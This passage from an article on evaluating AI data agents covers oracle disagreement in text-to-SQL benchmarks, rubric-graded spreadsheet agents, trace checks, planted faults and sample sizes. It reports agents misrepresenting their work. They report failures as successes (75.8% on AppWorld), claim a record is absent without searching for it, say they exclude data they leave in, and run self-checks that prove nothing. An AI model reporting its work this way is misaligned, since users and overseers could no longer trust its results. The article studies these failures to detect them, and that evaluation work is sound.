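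Two database experts then judged 1,028 answers from two of the models. They saw the question, the database design and the generated query, but not the reference query, the confidence score or any test result. They had to run each query instead of just reading it, and they agreed on whether it was right or wrong in 97.9% of cases. The same certificate had a different risk under each oracle:

| Oracle that judges the answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
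|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's single database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| The test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

On the single database, both models appeared about as safe as certified. The test suite understated the risk for XiYan-32B and overstated it for Kwai-32B, so using a stricter oracle is not always more cautious.

The suite accepted some wrong answers and rejected many correct ones. Experts judged 17.7% of the answers it accepted from XiYan-32B to be wrong, and 15.1% of those from Kwai-32B. Of the answers it rejected, they judged only 36.8% and 36.3% to be wrong. The expert figures depend partly on how ambiguous questions are counted, but with every method Liu and colleagues tried, the risk was at least six points higher than the certificate reported.

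Faulty reference queries explain some of the suite's mistakes. A different pair of experts checked 153 of them, including all those that an AI reviewer had called suspect:

| Group of questions | In the benchmark | Checked | Faulty reference queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer suspected the reference query | 73 | 73 | 40 |
| Suite rejected an answer, but the AI reviewer did not suspect the reference query | 130 | 40 | 8 |
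| Suite never rejected an answer | 305 | 40 | 3 |

Scaled up to the whole benchmark, this gives an estimated 89 faulty reference queries out of 508, or 17.5%, with a 95% interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. More test databases wouldn't solve this problem, because a generated query that makes the same mistake as the reference query returns the same results on every database.

The experts who checked the reference queries worked in the same laboratory as the researchers and knew the hypothesis. The study also covers only one benchmark family and only Qwen-based models, and experts judged the answers of only two models. The 20.0% and 17.2% therefore don't apply to other systems, but they show how much a formal guarantee can differ from what a knowledgeable person would conclude.

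### Don't validate a score with the oracle that built it

This experiment used the databases both to calculate the confidence score, by checking which of the 50 queries agreed, and to judge whether the answer was right.

Liu and colleagues built four kinds of agreement score, each once with the single database and once with the test suite. They measured how well each score predicted right answers by the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. For all four kinds of score and all four models, a score looked better when they judged the answers with the same oracle (the single database or the test suite) that they had used to build it.

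When measured with the suite, the score built on the suite beat the one built on the single database by 8.3 points for XiYan-32B and 9.2 points for Kwai-32B. When experts judged instead, the advantage fell to 1.5 points for XiYan-32B, which could have been chance, and 7.0 points for Kwai-32B.

The same thing can happen with the café's scripts. If last week had no returns, 50 scripts that treat returned goods differently from one another still have an agreement score of 100%. An evaluator who compares them with last week's correct total finds them all correct, so the score seems to work perfectly. A fair test of the score needs other evidence, such as a person's own calculation for a week with returns.

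### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a good result should meet. GDP.xlsx, for example, uses criteria that require every item of a set and forbid any others. Rubrics can also cover how a spreadsheet works. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 101 financial models from scratch and graded them on up to 126 of 129 criteria. Fixed rules decide 20 of the criteria, including whether the calculated answers are right, and a language model judges the other 109.

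These criteria can reveal a weakness before it produces a wrong number. In one task, the only agent to answer all 130 questions correctly had written the dates and the ten-year period directly into its model, which also broke when important inputs changed substantially. This may not matter for a spreadsheet that will be used once, but a weekly automation needs to handle new dates and data.

As with GDP.xlsx, an average over the criteria can be misleading. Many criteria concern layout and format, so an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%. To pass a task, an agent must get all the calculated answers right and violate few other criteria. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

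Human experts checked the language model's verdicts on 12 of the agents' workbooks. The model had wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria the workbooks met and missed 11.1% of those they violated.

### Right answers from wrong computations

A café script that mistakenly includes cancelled orders in its total still gives the right total in any week without cancellations. To find the mistake in such a week, an evaluator has to look at the computation. Trace evaluation does this by examining a record of the agent's steps, such as which tables it read and which joins and filters it applied.

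*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (August 2026) proposes that an agent first write an execution contract, a short list of the tables, filters, groups and calculations it intends to use. A program can then compare the contract with the query, which could expose the agent that claimed to exclude trial accounts but left them in.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev with three different prompts. It got 20, 22 and 24 right, but 11, 13 and 11 of those right answers failed the trace check. Between 46% and 59% of the right answers therefore had invalid traces.

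About half may not be the true share of right answers that came from wrong computations, because the check compares each query with the reference query and can reject a correct one that is written differently. Some reference queries are probably wrong too, given what Jin and Zhu found in the same benchmark. There were also so few right answers that the 95% intervals run from 26% to 79% across the three prompts. The experiment is better evidence that right answers can come with invalid traces than of how often they do.

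Traces are also useful when an agent reports that something doesn't exist. In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent claimed there was no record of an event without opening the document that contained it. A café agent might likewise report "no credits last week" without opening the invoices, and in most weeks it would be right. GroundEval scores the answer and the search separately.

An agent can also recover the data affected by a silent error and still answer wrongly. *RITE* (2026) plants silent errors in an online shop's tools and checks separately whether the agent recovered the affected data and whether its final answer solved the user's problem.

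### An evaluation for end-user automations

A good evaluation would start with real requests in the owners' own words, because editing them could remove the ambiguities that cause errors. Before any agent sees a request, an interviewer would ask the owner what it means and record the answers. For the café, the answers would cover tax, cancelled orders, returned goods, and whether "last week's orders" means orders placed or delivered. The agent would get only the original request, but it could ask questions of the owner or someone who has the recorded answers.

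Two people would then calculate the right result separately and resolve any difference before the test. This takes time, but the audits of BIRD and Spider-Realistic show that one person's reference isn't enough. The evaluators should also decide in advance which differences are harmless, such as a penny of rounding.

Real requests may not include every kind of error, so the evaluation also needs planted faults:

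| Kind of error | Planted fault | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete collection | Page 11 of the price list arrives empty | Try again, or report that 40 products are missing |
| Stale data | The exchange-rate page stops updating | Report the date of the rate |
| Misread document | An Italian invoice lists 1.250 brackets | Record 1,250 brackets |
| Wrong join | Oat milk appears twice in the price list | Count each order once |
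| Wrong definition | The order sheet has two date columns | Ask which to use, or state the assumption |
| Hidden tool failure | The invoice portal returns an empty list after a failed login | Report that the invoices are unavailable |

Each faulty task needs a matching task without the fault. Otherwise, an agent that added a warning to every result would seem to detect every fault.

Tests of scheduled scripts also need sources that change. The evaluators could save copies of the supplier's website and invoices and replay 12 weeks in an afternoon. In week 5, the supplier might start pricing oat milk by the case, and in week 9 it might move its invoices to a portal. Some changes should be harmless, such as a new page design with the same prices. With saved copies, every agent gets the same data and the evaluators know the right total for each week.

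Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so each should write its script from scratch several times. Every script would then run through all 12 weeks.

The evaluation should count four outcomes separately. A result is correct if it matches the recorded intent and arrives without a warning. It is silently wrong if it doesn't match and has no warning about the problem. A flagged run delivers a result with a specific warning, or holds it back and explains why. An undelivered run crashes or visibly fails to produce anything. Here are invented results for two agents with 200 runs each:

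| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 140 |
| Silently wrong | 30 | 6 |
| Flagged | 4 | 44 |
| Undelivered | 6 | 10 |

Agent A has a higher success rate than Agent B, 80% against 70%, but it gives the owner five times as many silent errors. Whether B is better depends on how much work its 44 flags cause, so the evaluators should also report how many of the flagged results were correct.

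A single failure rate would hide the difference between failures that are reported as successes and those that are not. In tests on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in personal apps, Advani found that among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures were reported as successes.

### How many runs to check

Suppose an evaluator checks 60 runs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰. With a true rate of 4.9%, it would still happen 5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 5%. For n runs without an error, the limit is roughly 3/n:

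| Independent runs checked, with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing the runs into categories weakens the evidence for each category. If the 60 runs are split equally among five kinds of fault, each kind has only 12 runs, and the agent could still fail on more than a fifth of cases of any one kind.

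Repeated runs of the same script also provide less evidence than the table suggests. A script that handles returns incorrectly could pass 60 weekly checks if there were no returns in those weeks. Checking 60 different automations provides much stronger evidence for a general claim about an agent than checking one automation 60 times.

The limits also assume that the oracle catches every error. If it misses one wrong result in ten, 60 runs without a detected error are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 5.4%.

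Comparing agents takes even more data. An evaluator needs roughly 700 independent runs per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between silent error rates of 10% and 15%. Giving both agents the same tasks can reduce this number, because some of the variation between tasks cancels out.

### What planted faults cannot show

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Poeltl and colleagues used a language model to check spreadsheets against a set of criteria. It missed 3.4% of the violations that people had deliberately added to finished spreadsheets and 11.1% of the violations in workbooks that agents had produced.

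The causes of real mistakes can also be hard to imitate. Of the attempts with wrong calculations, Poeltl and colleagues attributed 44% to misread instructions, 28% to a lack of professional judgement, and only 11% to building the model incorrectly after clear instructions. A wrong formula is easy to plant in a spreadsheet, but an agent that misreads the request may build the whole spreadsheet consistently around its mistake.

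The agents' own checks often missed such mistakes. In one task, an agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years' values, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those values, which is true of any average. This check might look useful in a test with a planted typing error, because it could catch the error, but it could never show that the average was a poor forecast.

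Evaluators also can't plant a fault that nobody has thought of. And because they choose how many faults of each kind to include, the results don't show how often silent errors occur in everyday use. Suppose an agent notices 90% of missing pages but only 20% of changed units. It will overlook 17% of real faults if nine in ten are missing pages, but 73% if nine in ten are changed units.
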